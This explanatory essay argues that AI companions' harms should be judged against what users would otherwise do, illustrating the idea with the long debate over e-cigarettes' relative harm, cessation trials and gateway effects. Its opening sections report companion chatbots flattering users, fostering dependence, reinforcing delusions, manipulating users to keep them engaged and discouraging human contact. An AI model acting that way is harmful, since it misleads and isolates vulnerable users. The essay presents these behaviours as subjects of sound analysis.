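# Judging the harms of AI companions against what users would otherwise do

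## What it means to compare a companion's harm with an alternative

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for friendship, emotional support or romance, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Some companions are dedicated apps, such as Replika, Character.ai and Nomi, which offer an artificial persona, often with a human-looking avatar and a memory of earlier conversations. Many people get much the same thing from ChatGPT or another general assistant, so a definition limited to dedicated apps would leave out most people who use AI this way. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support do so with a chatbot marketed for companionship.

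Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on how a survey words the question. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, 10% reported using chatbots for emotional support but only 4% for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Three months later, a survey at Elon University put companion users at 27% of adult internet users (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). But that survey counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. About a fifth of this group had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%.

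The numbers are higher among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) estimates that dedicated companion apps had 68 million monthly and 16 million daily users in the English-language market in October 2025, though some people who use several apps are counted more than once.

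The gravest allegations against these products concern deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long involvement with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT. JCOTS lists other harms that researchers have associated with chatbots, including emotional dependence, delusions reinforced by a chatbot's agreement, and manipulation that keeps users talking or paying. It also lists displacement, in which time spent with a technology reduces time or contact with other people. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, describes two ways this can happen. The companion competes directly for time and emotional investment, and its constant accommodation may make the give-and-take of human relationships seem not worth the trouble.

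Users report mostly good effects. In the Elon survey, 77% often or sometimes felt better after talking to the AI, and 16% felt worse. About 35% thought it agreed with them too much, and 6% said it had discouraged them from talking with other people. *Frictionless Love* (2026) also found mixed effects among users of companion chatbots, with intimacy and emotional connection alongside distraction, manipulation and stress.

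The wider public is more pessimistic. In a Pew survey of June 2026, summarised in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of American adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the reverse. These answers are hard to interpret because a respondent who pictured a lonely person with a friend to ring could disagree about chatbots with one who pictured a lonely person with nobody, even if they agreed on every fact. In the Gallup data, young people with AI friends were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the AI or whether the AI supplemented or replaced human company. Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, raised the missing question in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental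 Health?* (May 2025): what alternatives do heavy users have, and how accessible are they?

### Tappin's argument

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people if they had not used the companion. Nobody can observe it directly, because a person who spent an evening with Replika can't also have spent that evening without it. Researchers therefore compare the companion with another activity or product, called the comparator. Even a sound study can use a comparator that is very different from what its subjects would have done at home.

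In his mid-2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot is the difference between what happens when someone uses it and what would have happened otherwise. The same chatbot's effect can therefore change in size, or even flip from harm to benefit, if the alternative changes.

Tappin's opening example is a paper in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise. Tappin accepts this result but disputes the conclusion that sycophantic AI harms the people who adopt it. In one experiment, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic AI to regard the user's conduct as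 unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The paper also reported that chatbots affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were largely strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. After a quarrel, people are more likely to talk to a spouse or a friend, who may well take their side. Tappin argues only that the experiments do not settle whether friends flatter more than chatbots.

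A new drug may do better than a placebo but no better than the treatment patients already receive, so medical trials often compare new drugs with existing treatments. Tappin applies the point to a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health treatment. Over four weeks, it improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders relative to a control group on a waiting list. Critics replied that being on a waiting list may itself make people worse, which would make the chatbot look better than it would against a human therapist, or against no treatment and no list. But therapists are scarce, and some patients would otherwise wait months for one. Tappin finds a similar pattern in loneliness experiments, where a chatbot did better than YouTube but no better than a stranger online, and in studies of factual knowledge, where chatbots did better than no information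 and about as well as searching the web.

On this view, the right comparator depends on the purpose. For learning how chatbots affect individuals and society, it is whatever people would otherwise have been doing. The European Union's AI Act also requires this kind of comparison. It prohibits manipulative AI systems that lead people to a harmful decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that says what "otherwise" means. It could mean no AI, a different version of the same AI, or the other people and media the user would have consulted.

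The argument's logic is hard to fault, and Tappin himself says it is not new, but it is difficult to apply. Memory and stated intentions are poor guides to what people would have done, and records of online behaviour miss whatever happens offline. One way around this is a deactivation experiment, which pays randomly chosen users to stop using a technology and measures what changes. This helps because the participants decide for themselves how to fill the time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a two-week abstention trial with ChatGPT users, though most of them used it for productivity and few for company.

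### The arithmetic

Substitution means using one product or activity in place of another, and different users of the same companion substitute it for different things. The mix of alternatives is the shares of users who would otherwise have done each of several things. Given the mix, the effect of the companion on the average user is a weighted sum:

**net effect per user = the sum, over all alternatives, of (share who would have done it) × (wellbeing with the companion − wellbeing with that alternative)**

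The same companion can help or harm its users on average, depending on how many of them would otherwise have seen a friend. Suppose that an evening with the companion leaves a person 1 point better off than an evening alone and 2 points worse off than an evening with a friend, and that these are the only alternatives. If *p* is the share of users who would have seen a friend, the average effect is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−2), or 1 − 3*p*, which is zero when *p* is one third. If one user in ten would have seen a friend, the average user gains 0.7 points. If half of them would have, the average user loses 0.5 points.

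At the break-even point, the average effect is zero, but two in three users are a point better off and the third is two points worse off. Averages also obscure rare disasters. If one user in 10,000 in the example also suffers a catastrophe worth 1,000 points, the average falls by only 0.1 and the break-even share moves from 33% to 30%. A regulator might reasonably give that user's harm far more weight than it has in the average.

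The two levels of wellbeing inside the formula's bracket have to belong to the same people. One respondent in the Elon survey said that ill health had left them very isolated and that they relied on AI for social needs, whereas 59% of the companion users surveyed would generally rather talk with friends and family than with AI. It would be a mistake to measure the companion's benefit to users like that respondent and then subtract the value of a friend's company to users in the 59%. Some use also replaces no other activity. Some people in the same survey talked to the AI while driving or cooking, and their alternative is to drive or cook with the radio on.

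The alternatives to a companion can also change over time. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* suggests that getting used to undemanding company may make friends seem tiresome, in which case an evening with a friend would be worth less to the user next year than it is this year. Tappin adds that where nearly everyone has a chatbot, the friend a user would have called may be busy with their own. An experiment that lasts fifteen minutes or even a month treats as fixed some things that companions might change over several years.

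### Worse than nothing, worse than the alternative, or worse than it could have been

Arguments about AI companions often mix up three questions. Is the product worse than nothing? Is it worse than what it replaces? Is it worse than the same kind of product with the safeguards its maker could reasonably have added?

The easiest comparison is with nothing, using a waiting list or a quiet room, and it can expose a product that does damage by itself. But people given "nothing" to do are still doing something, and sitting alone with one's thoughts has its own effects. A comparison with what the product replaces requires knowing the mix of things users would otherwise do, which is hard to establish. A comparison with a better design does not require this knowledge. Suppose that in the invented example, a companion that encouraged users to ring their friends would leave each of them half a point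 better off than the present version does. The present version then falls half a point short for everybody, including those who would otherwise have been alone. The *Science* experiments on sycophancy compare one chatbot with another in this way, so they are good evidence on how to build chatbots, but they cannot show whether people should stop using them.

A company may be right that its app is better than an evening alone, and a plaintiff may also be right that the app was needlessly dangerous, because they can be comparing it with different alternatives. A parent deciding whether a child may have a companion needs to know what that child would do instead. A legislature considering a ban needs to know the mix of things people across the whole population would do instead, including moving to another chatbot, as some users would. Anyone writing a rule about design needs to compare the app's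 design with another design.

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define harm using two of these comparisons. They propose that a companion harms its user or another person if that person is worse off overall than they would have been either without the companion or with one whose designers had been more responsible. In the world without the companion, the user does whatever they would have done instead. Being worse off than in just one of these two worlds is enough to count as harm. For example, a companion that jealously discourages its user from seeing other people can count as harmful even if the user was already lonely, because a more responsible design would not have isolated them. Philosophers call this type of definition a counterfactual comparative account of harm, and it has critics.

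Knox and colleagues narrow the definition in two ways. They do not weigh harm to some people against benefits to others, so their framework can identify harms but cannot give a net effect, as the formula does. They also do not count a failure to benefit as a harm, which is slightly at odds with using the better-designed world as a comparison. A companion might leave its user 1 point better off than no companion, when a more responsible one would have left them 1.5 points better off. The missing half-point is a harm under the definition, but it also looks like a failure to benefit, which they exclude. How one classifies such cases will decide a fair number of complaints about products that do some good.

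### Harm reduction and the precedent of e-cigarettes

In public health, harm reduction is the effort to lower the damage done by a behaviour without requiring people to give it up, which involves judging a product against a worse alternative. Needle exchanges, the standard example, supply clean syringes to people who inject drugs, on the reasoning that many would otherwise use shared ones. Defenders compare the exchanges with needle sharing, while opponents tend to compare them with abstinence.

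E-cigarettes are the most instructive precedent for AI companions because people have argued for more than a decade about what they substitute for. The device heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales, without burning tobacco. A smoker who switches completely gives up cigarette smoke, while a teenager who starts to vape but would never have smoked takes on a risk, and perhaps a dependence, with no offsetting benefit. Few people on either side deny that both kinds of user exist, but they disagree about how many there are of each, how many smokers would have quit anyway, and how many keep smoking while they vape.

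Those disputes are about the shares in the formula, and tobacco researchers have tried to settle them with randomised trials, population surveys and studies of what people did after governments imposed taxes and bans. Their task was easier in one respect, because their main comparator, the cigarette, is a single product whose dangers doctors have documented for generations. The alternatives to an AI companion range from scrolling through short videos to dinner with a friend, and for many of them there is no settled measure of how good or bad they are.

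## The estimate that e-cigarettes are 95% less harmful than smoking

The best-known number in the e-cigarette debate is an estimate of relative harm, which is one product's harm to its user as a fraction of another's. In August 2015 Public Health England, then the country's public health agency, announced that e-cigarettes were around 95% less harmful than smoking. The figure came from a panel of experts who met in London for two days in July 2013 and scored nicotine products for harm. No study had followed vapers and smokers for decades to compare how many died.

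### How the panel scored the products

*Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes the exercise. The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, founded by the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, picked people from pharmacology, toxicology, medicine, psychiatry, policy and law. The group used multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for comparing things whose differences can't be measured in a single unit. Tobacco's harms, for example, include lung disease, lost income and smuggling, and there is no natural way to add them up.

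The panel chose 12 products, including cigarettes, pipes, snus (a Scandinavian oral tobacco), e-cigarettes and nicotine patches. It then agreed on 14 criteria. Seven covered harm to users: two kinds of death, two kinds of illness, dependence, loss of things such as income or a home, and loss of relationships. The other seven covered harm to everyone else: injury, crime, environmental damage, family hardship, international damage such as deforestation, economic cost and community decline.

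On each criterion, the panel gave the most harmful product a score of 100 and scored the others relative to it. Zero meant no harm, and 50 meant half as harmful. The scores were worldwide averages, and the panel inferred them where there were no data. For instance, the panel members knew of hardly any deaths from an overdose of smoking, so they gave cigarettes a low score for direct poisoning. They scored e-cigarettes higher because someone could get access to the nicotine liquid.

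A score of 100 means only "worst on this criterion", and the worst product for poisoning may do far less damage than the worst product for disease. To correct for this, the panel used swing weighting, asking how big the difference in harm was between the best and worst products on each criterion, and how much that difference mattered. The panel gave the criterion with the most important difference a weight of 100 and the others proportionately less, and a computer program rescaled the weights to add up to 100.

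In an invented example with two criteria, cigarettes score 100 for disease and 10 for poisoning, while e-cigarettes score 5 for disease and 100 for poisoning. If one panel gives disease a weight of 99 and poisoning a weight of 1, cigarettes get 99.1 points overall and e-cigarettes 5.95, so e-cigarettes are 6% as harmful. If a second panel cares more about poisoning and gives the same scores weights of 90 and 10, the totals are 91 and 14.5, and e-cigarettes are 16% as harmful. Nutt and colleagues acknowledge that weights are value judgements, which data could not settle, and suggest consulting the public about them.

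In the exercise, cigarettes scored 99.6 overall. Small cigars came next with 67 (the paper's abstract has 64), followed by pipes with 22. E-cigarettes scored 4, just below snus, and nicotine replacement products such as patches scored about 2.

The overall scores partly reflect how widely each product is used, as well as what it does to the person using it. People smoke small cigars much as they smoke cigarettes, and both products scored 100 for three of the most important harms to users, yet small cigars were rated a third less harmful overall. Nutt and colleagues attribute the gap to economic cost and injury, two criteria that took account of how widely people use each product around the world. If every smoker switched to e-cigarettes, the economic cost of e-cigarettes would rise even though the devices had not changed. For a smoker thinking of switching, only the harm to users is relevant.

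Nutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had little firm data on most kinds of harm for most of the products, and that knowledge of the hazards of e-cigarettes was at a very early stage.

### How 5% became a headline

*E-cigarettes* (McNeill, Brose and colleagues, 2015), a review commissioned by Public Health England, reported that, by the panel's scores, e-cigarettes had 4% of the harm of cigarettes overall and 5% of the harm to users. The 5% figure is the source of "95% less harmful". It is higher than the overall figure because nearly all of the e-cigarette's 4 points were for harm to users, and harm to users accounted for only 67 of the 100 points available.

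In the review's chapter on safety, McNeill and colleagues considered whether some recent alarming studies were a reason to abandon the old estimate, but did not work out a new one. In one study, a machine puffing on an e-cigarette at maximum power produced so much formaldehyde that a day's vaping would exceed the level in cigarette smoke by 5 to 15 times. When seven vapers tried a similar device at that setting, the overheated liquid tasted so acrid that none of them could use it. At normal settings, the device gave off little or no formaldehyde. McNeill and colleagues concluded that 95% still appeared to be a reasonable estimate.

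Their introduction repeated the panel's caveat about the lack of hard evidence. The foreword by the agency's chief executive and Public Health England's press release, *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*, both left it out. By December 2018 the agency had strengthened the claim and was telling smokers that vaping was "at least" 95% safer (Kmietowicz 2018, *Public Health England insists e-cigarettes are 95% safer than smoking*, BMJ).

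Within nine days of publishing the review, Public Health England released a note from the review's authors explaining the estimate. Whalan (2018), a vape shop owner, reproduced the reasoning in a submission to an Australian legislature. The reasoning was that the harmful constituents of smoke are either absent from e-cigarette vapour or present, mostly at far below 5% of the dose a smoker gets, and that the main chemicals found only in vapour have no known link to serious risk. This is a better argument than the panel's scores because it rests on measurements. But harm does not necessarily fall in proportion to dose, and the argument holds only if chemists have measured the substances that matter.

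### The objections and the reply

The Lancet published a hostile editorial the same month, reproduced in *E-cigarettes* by the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance (SEATCA). The editors called the panel's work an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" for a national agency's main message. They argued that the panel had almost no evidence of harm to go on, and that its organisers had used no formal criterion to recruit its members, who had "no prespecified expertise in tobacco control". They also pointed to conflicts of interest. Riccardo Polosa, a panel member, had been a consultant to an e-cigarette distributor and was chief scientific adviser to an Italian anti-smoking league that had supported the study.

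The editors were wrong to claim that McNeill and colleagues had not reported the caveat about evidence, though they were right that the public announcement lacked it. According to Planet of the Vapes (2015), McNeill and colleagues replied that the editorial had attacked one of their 185 references and ignored the rest of a 111-page report. This defence is weak because that reference was the main source of the 95% figure in the headlines.

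Some supporters of e-cigarettes disliked the number too. The R Street Institute's *British government backs e-cigarettes for smokers* welcomed the review and described vapour as vastly safer than smoke, but it called the panel's figures "guestimates" and argued that the agency should not have given a percentage.

The panel answered in the Lancet the following year. Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking*, made three main points:

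- **Evidence.** There is abundant evidence about cigarettes. Companies had sold millions of e-cigarettes since 2006, and the scarcity of reports of serious harm was itself evidence.
- **Expertise.** The members had published more than 300 relevant papers between them, and their task was to compare the harms of products, which does not require expertise in tobacco policy.
- **Bias.** The main funder, EuroSwiss Health, had told them that it took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies. Members had to defend their scores in front of the others, so no single biased person could have had much influence on the result.

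The point about evidence is good for poisonings, burns and other harms that appear quickly. It is much weaker for cancer, since the first e-cigarette had gone on sale only about nine years before the panel met. The reply on bias covers one partisan member among neutral ones, but not a panel where most members arrived with similar views. Nutt and colleagues also reported that the results held up when they varied the scores and weights. This check is reassuring about small errors, but it cannot reveal a harm that no panel member knew about.

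In 2020 the psychologist Thomas Eissenberg and five co-authors argued in the American Journal of Public Health that the figure was out of date, even if it had once been right. VCU News' *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are ‘95% safer’ is not valid* summarises their case. Many e-cigarettes had 10 to 20 times the power of most models sold over the counter in 2013, and more power produces more aerosol, with more nicotine and other toxicants. Manufacturers had begun adding acid to the nicotine, which makes strong liquids easier to inhale, and were selling concentrations above 60 milligrams per millilitre. New studies had also linked vaping to wheezing, inflamed lungs and changes in blood pressure and heart rate.

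The point about devices is hard to answer, because an estimate of relative harm applies to two particular products, and e-cigarettes kept changing. How much this matters depends on the country. Britain limits nicotine to 20 milligrams per millilitre, a third of the strength that worried Eissenberg's group, although inspectors in Scotland found in late 2021 that many disposable vapes were over the limit. The group also objected that people who vape are more likely to start smoking later. That could be a serious drawback of e-cigarettes, but it doesn't affect how harmful vaping is compared with smoking.

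Eissenberg went further in an interview, saying that nobody knew whether vaping was less lethal than smoking, as lethal or more so. The long-term death rate is unknown, but that does not make the three possibilities equally likely, because many of the toxicants in smoke are missing from vapour or present only in small amounts.

### Later reviews

Later reviewers had more biomarkers, which are measurements, usually from blood, urine or breath, of the toxicants a person has absorbed or of early signs of damage to the body. *Nicotine vaping in England* (Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, 2022), the eighth report in a series that Public Health England began, systematically reviewed both kinds of biomarker. It concluded that vaping poses "a small fraction of the risks of smoking" in the short and medium term, but that it is not risk-free, particularly for people who have never smoked.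 It also called for more studies of people who had vaped for over a year.

The Royal College of Physicians' *E-cigarettes and harm reduction* (2024) repeated that conclusion. Glantz (2024), a long-standing critic of e-cigarettes, noted in *Why is the Royal College of Physicians concluding e-cigs reduce harm* that the College no longer promoted the 95% figure, but complained that the College had ignored studies associating vaping with actual disease.

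Studies of disease are less favourable to e-cigarettes than studies of biomarkers. *How effective are electronic cigarettes for reducing respiratory and cardiovascular risk* (2020), a systematic review, found that smokers who had switched to e-cigarettes had about 40% lower odds of respiratory problems than people who still smoked, but no lower odds of cardiovascular problems. The review draws on a few studies with serious limitations. People who switch also still have damage from years of smoking, so these results probably understate the difference in harm between the two products.

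Wilson, Summers and colleagues tried to replace the panel's judgement with a calculation based on biomarkers. In 2021 they estimated that vaping could be about a third as harmful as smoking, more than six times the panel's 5%. They withdrew the estimate in *Correction* (2022) and now consider any number premature. They had used only five studies, which together measured seven biomarkers and did not cover formaldehyde, fine particles or toxic metals. Two of the studies had industry funding, and one measured people only hours after they had used the product. Some of the supposed vapers were probably still smoking, which would make vaping look more harmful than it is, while the missing toxicants could make it look less harmful.

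They also describe the experiment that would help most in the short term. Researchers would house smokers in a closed facility and randomly assign them to keep smoking, switch entirely to vaping, or give up both. The third group is important because it would let researchers measure how harmful vaping is compared with using neither product, as well as how much less harmful it is than smoking.

The most recent major review, Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* (August 2026), covers how well e-cigarettes help smokers quit, not their relative harm. Thirteen years after the panel met, there is good evidence that smokers who switch completely take in far fewer toxicants, but nobody has established that the remaining harm is 5% of smoking's rather than, say, 2% or 20%.

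### What relative harm leaves out

If vaping is exactly 5% as harmful as smoking, a smoker who switches completely avoids 95% of the harm of smoking from then on. A smoker who would otherwise have quit, or a teenager who would never have used nicotine, takes on 5% of that harm by vaping. In the formula for net effect per user, relative harm helps determine the bracketed term for each group, but not how many people are in the group.

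If the newcomers never go on to smoke and vaping is 5% as harmful as smoking, one smoker who switches completely offsets the harm to 19 newcomers, because 19 times 5% is 95%. If vaping is a third as harmful as smoking, one switch offsets the harm to only two. The overall effect therefore depends on both the relative harm and the numbers of switchers and newcomers. Public Health England acknowledged in its 2015 press release that the benefit to public health depended on e-cigarettes leading smokers out of smoking without leading children and non-smokers into it.

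If newcomers to vaping go on to smoke, the relative harm of vaping hardly matters. *Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products* discusses an American model in which e-cigarettes were 95% less harmful than smoking, yet the population still lost 1.51 million years of life. The modellers estimated that e-cigarettes would lead 2,070 more adults to quit smoking and 168,000 more young people to become smokers. When they assumed that e-cigarettes were only 50% less harmful, the loss rose only slightly, to 1.6 million years. The reviewers criticise the model, partly for assuming that only smokers who had tried to quit in the past year would switch. But with the same estimates of quitting and starting, even completely harmless e-cigarettes would have led to a loss of about 1.5 million years of life.

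## Whether vaping replaces smoking or adds to it

It is easier to study how many smokers e-cigarettes draw away from cigarettes, because researchers can randomly assign which smokers get one. They can then use the group without e-cigarettes to estimate what would have happened to the group that vapes.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, updates its review of these trials as new ones appear. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* summarises the August 2026 edition, which covers 80 studies of 29,861 adult smokers. People counted as having quit if they had not smoked for at least six months, even if they still vaped.

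| What the other group got | People in the trials | Quitters per 100 in that group | Extra quitters per 100 with nicotine e-cigarettes | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum | 4,114 | 6 | about 4 | high |
| E-cigarettes without nicotine | 1,918 | 6 | about 2 | moderate |
| Behavioural support only, or no help | 7,214 | 5 | about 4 | low |

The numbers of extra quitters in the first two rows come from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026). The figure in the last row is calculated from the risk ratio, which is the quit rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* (2026) gives a ratio of 1.75, and 1.75 times 5 is nearly 9.

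The comparison with patches and gum is the most reliable, though the gain could plausibly be anywhere from one to seven extra quitters per 100. The comparison with little or no help is graded low because participants knew which treatment they had, and people given nothing may try less hard. The numbers per 100 also depend on the assumed quit rate for patches. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), the previous edition of the review, used the rate expected among smokers who get limited support and applied the risk ratio to it. Where smokers get more help, more of them would quit in both groups.

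The trials do not prove that vaping works better than every other way to quit. Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the trials mix different kinds of nicotine replacement, so vaping may be no better than proper support plus a patch and a faster product such as gum. Even with an e-cigarette, at least nine in ten people who tried to quit did not succeed.

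### Ordinary buyers and dual use

The trials gave e-cigarettes to smokers to help them quit, but the people who buy them in shops are more varied. According to *Vaping cessation interventions*, more than 65% of American vapers aged 18 to 24 have never smoked, while more than 95% of vapers aged 65 and over are current or former smokers.

Even among smokers, the trials estimate the effect of vaping only for those who would otherwise have tried to quit with patches or without help. Vaping raises the chance of quitting by about 4 percentage points for the first group and, less certainly, by about the same for the second. The trials don't cover smokers with no plans to quit, who might drift away from cigarettes after taking up vaping, or might use it to get through flights and office hours and so put off quitting for years. They also don't measure how many buyers are in each group.

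Studies of smokers who choose to vape are less encouraging. *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use* (Soneji, Sung and colleagues, 2018) uses an odds ratio of 0.86 for quitting among smokers who wanted to quit, taken from an earlier meta-analysis. This means that vapers' odds of quitting (the chance of quitting divided by the chance of not quitting) were 14% lower than other smokers'. But only two of the seven studies behind this figure were randomised trials. Smokers often turn to e-cigarettes after other methods have failed, so those who vape tend to be people who find quitting harder to begin with. Surveys that recruit smokers who already vape also miss everyone who took up vaping and promptly quit smoking. The randomised trials are better evidence that e-cigarettes can help a smoker quit, but neither kind of study establishes how many people who buy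 e-cigarettes quit smoking.

Many smokers who take up vaping keep smoking, which researchers call dual use. *Smokers who have not tried alternative nicotine products*, a study of a 2019 British survey, reports that around one in five smokers also vape. It describes dual use as unlikely to reduce a smoker's intake of toxicants by much, although getting nicotine elsewhere does help people smoke fewer cigarettes. *Harm Reduction Implications of Vaping Overtaking Smoking in Great Britain* gives a more favourable assessment, because many dual users report cutting down and the risk of disease rises with the number of cigarettes smoked. However, the risk does not fall in proportion to the number of cigarettes, and some of it remains even at a few a day.

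Whether dual use (both smoking and vaping) is good or bad for someone depends on what they would otherwise have done. Suppose smoking does 100 units of harm, cutting down removes 30, and vaping adds 5. A dual user then suffers 75 units of harm, which is 25 fewer than if they had kept smoking as before but 75 more than if they had quit. One dual user who would have quit therefore cancels out the benefit to three who would have kept smoking. A survey that records only whether people smoke and vape doesn't show which of these they would have done.

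### Why later smoking does not prove a gateway

Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the senior author of the Cochrane review, said in HealthDay's *Nicotine e-cigarettes help smokers quit, review concludes* (2026) that the main concern about e-cigarettes is their use by people who don't smoke and would not otherwise have smoked. Most of the argument is about teenagers, and it has three main hypotheses. Vaping may be a gateway to smoking for teenagers who would not otherwise have smoked. It may divert teenagers from cigarettes they would otherwise have taken up. Or the same traits may lead teenagers to both products without either causing the other, which researchers call common liability. All three can be true at once, for different teenagers.

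Young people who vape are more likely to smoke later. *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies and found this consistently. In one American survey in the review, 19% of the 12- to 17-year-olds who had tried vaping but never smoked had tried a cigarette by the next round, compared with 4% of those who had never vaped.

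A gap of that size can appear even if vaping has no effect on smoking. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, of whom 200 are risk-takers and 800 are cautious. Half of the risk-takers vape, but only 5% of the cautious ones do. Whether or not they vape, 20% of the risk-takers and 2% of the cautious teenagers will try a cigarette. The vapers are then 100 risk-takers and 40 cautious teenagers, and about 21 of these 140 (15%) will try a cigarette. The non-vapers are 100 risk-takers and 760 cautious teenagers, and about 35 of these 860 (4%) will. The vapers are more than three times as likely to try a cigarette, but the same number of teenagers would try one if nobody vaped.

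A trial could show whether vaping replaces smoking or adds to it, but no ethics committee would let researchers give e-cigarettes to teenagers who don't smoke. Researchers have to use other methods to estimate what teenagers who vape would have done without e-cigarettes.

### Cohort studies and risk factors

Most of the evidence comes from cohort studies, which follow the same people over several years. Researchers usually analyse them with regression, a statistical method that compares vapers with non-vapers who are similar in other recorded ways, such as age or whether their parents smoke. Begh and colleagues found 19 cohort studies with at least 5,000 participants that looked at whether teenagers and young adults had ever vaped. In 18 of them, those who had vaped were more likely to take up smoking, even after adjusting for other recorded differences.

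Estimates of how much more likely vapers are to smoke later depend on what researchers adjust for. Sun and colleagues (2022), one of the teams in the review, used the Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH), a large American survey that supplies much of the data in this debate. After adjusting only for social and demographic differences, they found that vapers had four to six times the odds of later smoking. When they also adjusted for exposure to tobacco users, openness to smoking and other risky behaviour, the ratio fell to about 2 in the three earlier periods and about 1.4 in the two most recent, where the remaining difference could be due to chance. The one large study that found no link, by Cheng and colleagues (2019), had adjusted for a general inclination to use tobacco products.

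These results favour common liability, but adjusting for too much can hide a real gateway effect. Vaping might make a teenager more open to cigarettes or bring them into a group of friends who smoke. Adjusting for openness or friends would then remove part of the effect being measured.

Some cohort studies also support a gateway effect much more strongly. Staff and colleagues (2022) followed British children from infancy, so their records began well before the children could have vaped. Children who had vaped by 14 had 5.3 times the odds of having smoked by 17, and adjustment barely changed the figure. Owotomo and colleagues (2020) found that, among American adolescents who did not intend to smoke, vapers had 4.6 times the odds of later smoking. Among those who did intend to smoke, the odds ratio was only 1.6, which could have been due to chance.

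Common liability does not easily explain that last finding, that vaping best predicted smoking among the teenagers who seemed least inclined to smoke. But the finding is not conclusive, because an odds ratio tends to be larger where few people would smoke anyway, since the same number of extra smokers is a bigger proportional increase. A teenager who vapes but denies any intention to smoke may also be less cautious than the answer suggests. Begh and colleagues judged all the large cohort studies to be at serious or critical risk of bias, and rated the certainty that vaping causes young people to start smoking as very low.

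Another approach is to predict how likely teenagers are to smoke from their circumstances. Mongilio and colleagues (2025) did this for British 16- and 17-year-olds in 1974, 1986 and 2018. Smoking in this age group fell from 33% to 25% to 12% over those years, but they estimated that vapers in 2018 had a 43.4% probability of smoking, compared with 1.4% for non-users. They suggested that vaping might be undoing some of tobacco control's success.

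*Will "third of UK teenagers who vape... go on to start smoking"?* (2025), by the tobacco researcher Arielle Selya, criticised the study. Selya argued that its results could also support common liability, because teenagers with risk factors for smoking were concentrated among vapers. Mongilio's team had estimated smoking from those risk factors, even though the survey recorded who smoked, and had not shown that the estimates were accurate. In Selya's research, such models identified non-smokers much better than smokers and so predicted too much smoking. The 2018 model also used vaping as a predictor, which was impossible for 1974, so its results were not comparable with the earlier ones.

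Her most damaging objection is to the comparison between generations. The study compared the 11% of teenagers who vaped in 2018 with all teenagers in 1974. A high-risk tenth of one generation can easily look worse than the average of another, and that doesn't show what that tenth would have done without e-cigarettes.

### Causal-inference methods

*Logistic regression is not enough*, a May 2026 preprint by Foxon and Niaura, claims that the gateway effect disappears in its analysis. They object that earlier studies recorded only whether a teenager had smoked, which puts someone who had one cigarette at a party in the same category as a daily smoker. They also object that ordinary regression assumes simple relationships between smoking and its causes, and that its odds ratios compare different people when the question is what the same people would have done otherwise.

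They used PATH data on 6,824 adolescents, of whom 6,358 had never smoked, and measured the change in how many days out of 30 each one smoked. Their method, Bayesian additive regression trees, combines many decision trees, each dividing people by characteristics such as whether their friends smoke. After fitting the model to the data, they used it to predict every adolescent's smoking twice, first as if they vaped and then as if they did not. The average difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of vaping.

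Vaping reduced smoking by nearly two days a month among adolescents who had already smoked and increased it by 0.2 to 0.3 days among those who had never smoked. Foxon and Niaura call the second result null because they had decided in advance that a change of less than one day was not clinically meaningful, reasoning that nobody can smoke on a fraction of a day.

This is a mistake, because 0.3 days is an average over a group. The average would rise by that much if one vaper in 100 became a daily smoker and the other 99 never smoked, and a regulator would care about that harm. The result is also compatible with a larger number of teenagers smoking occasionally or, at the bottom of the range, with almost no effect.

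Foxon and Niaura also found a small effect without the new method. An ordinary linear model of the same outcome again gave 0.3 days, with a wider margin of error. Their conventional analysis of whether the never-smokers went on to smoke gave an odds ratio of 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 5.1. The data include too few vapers and new smokers to support firm conclusions by any method.

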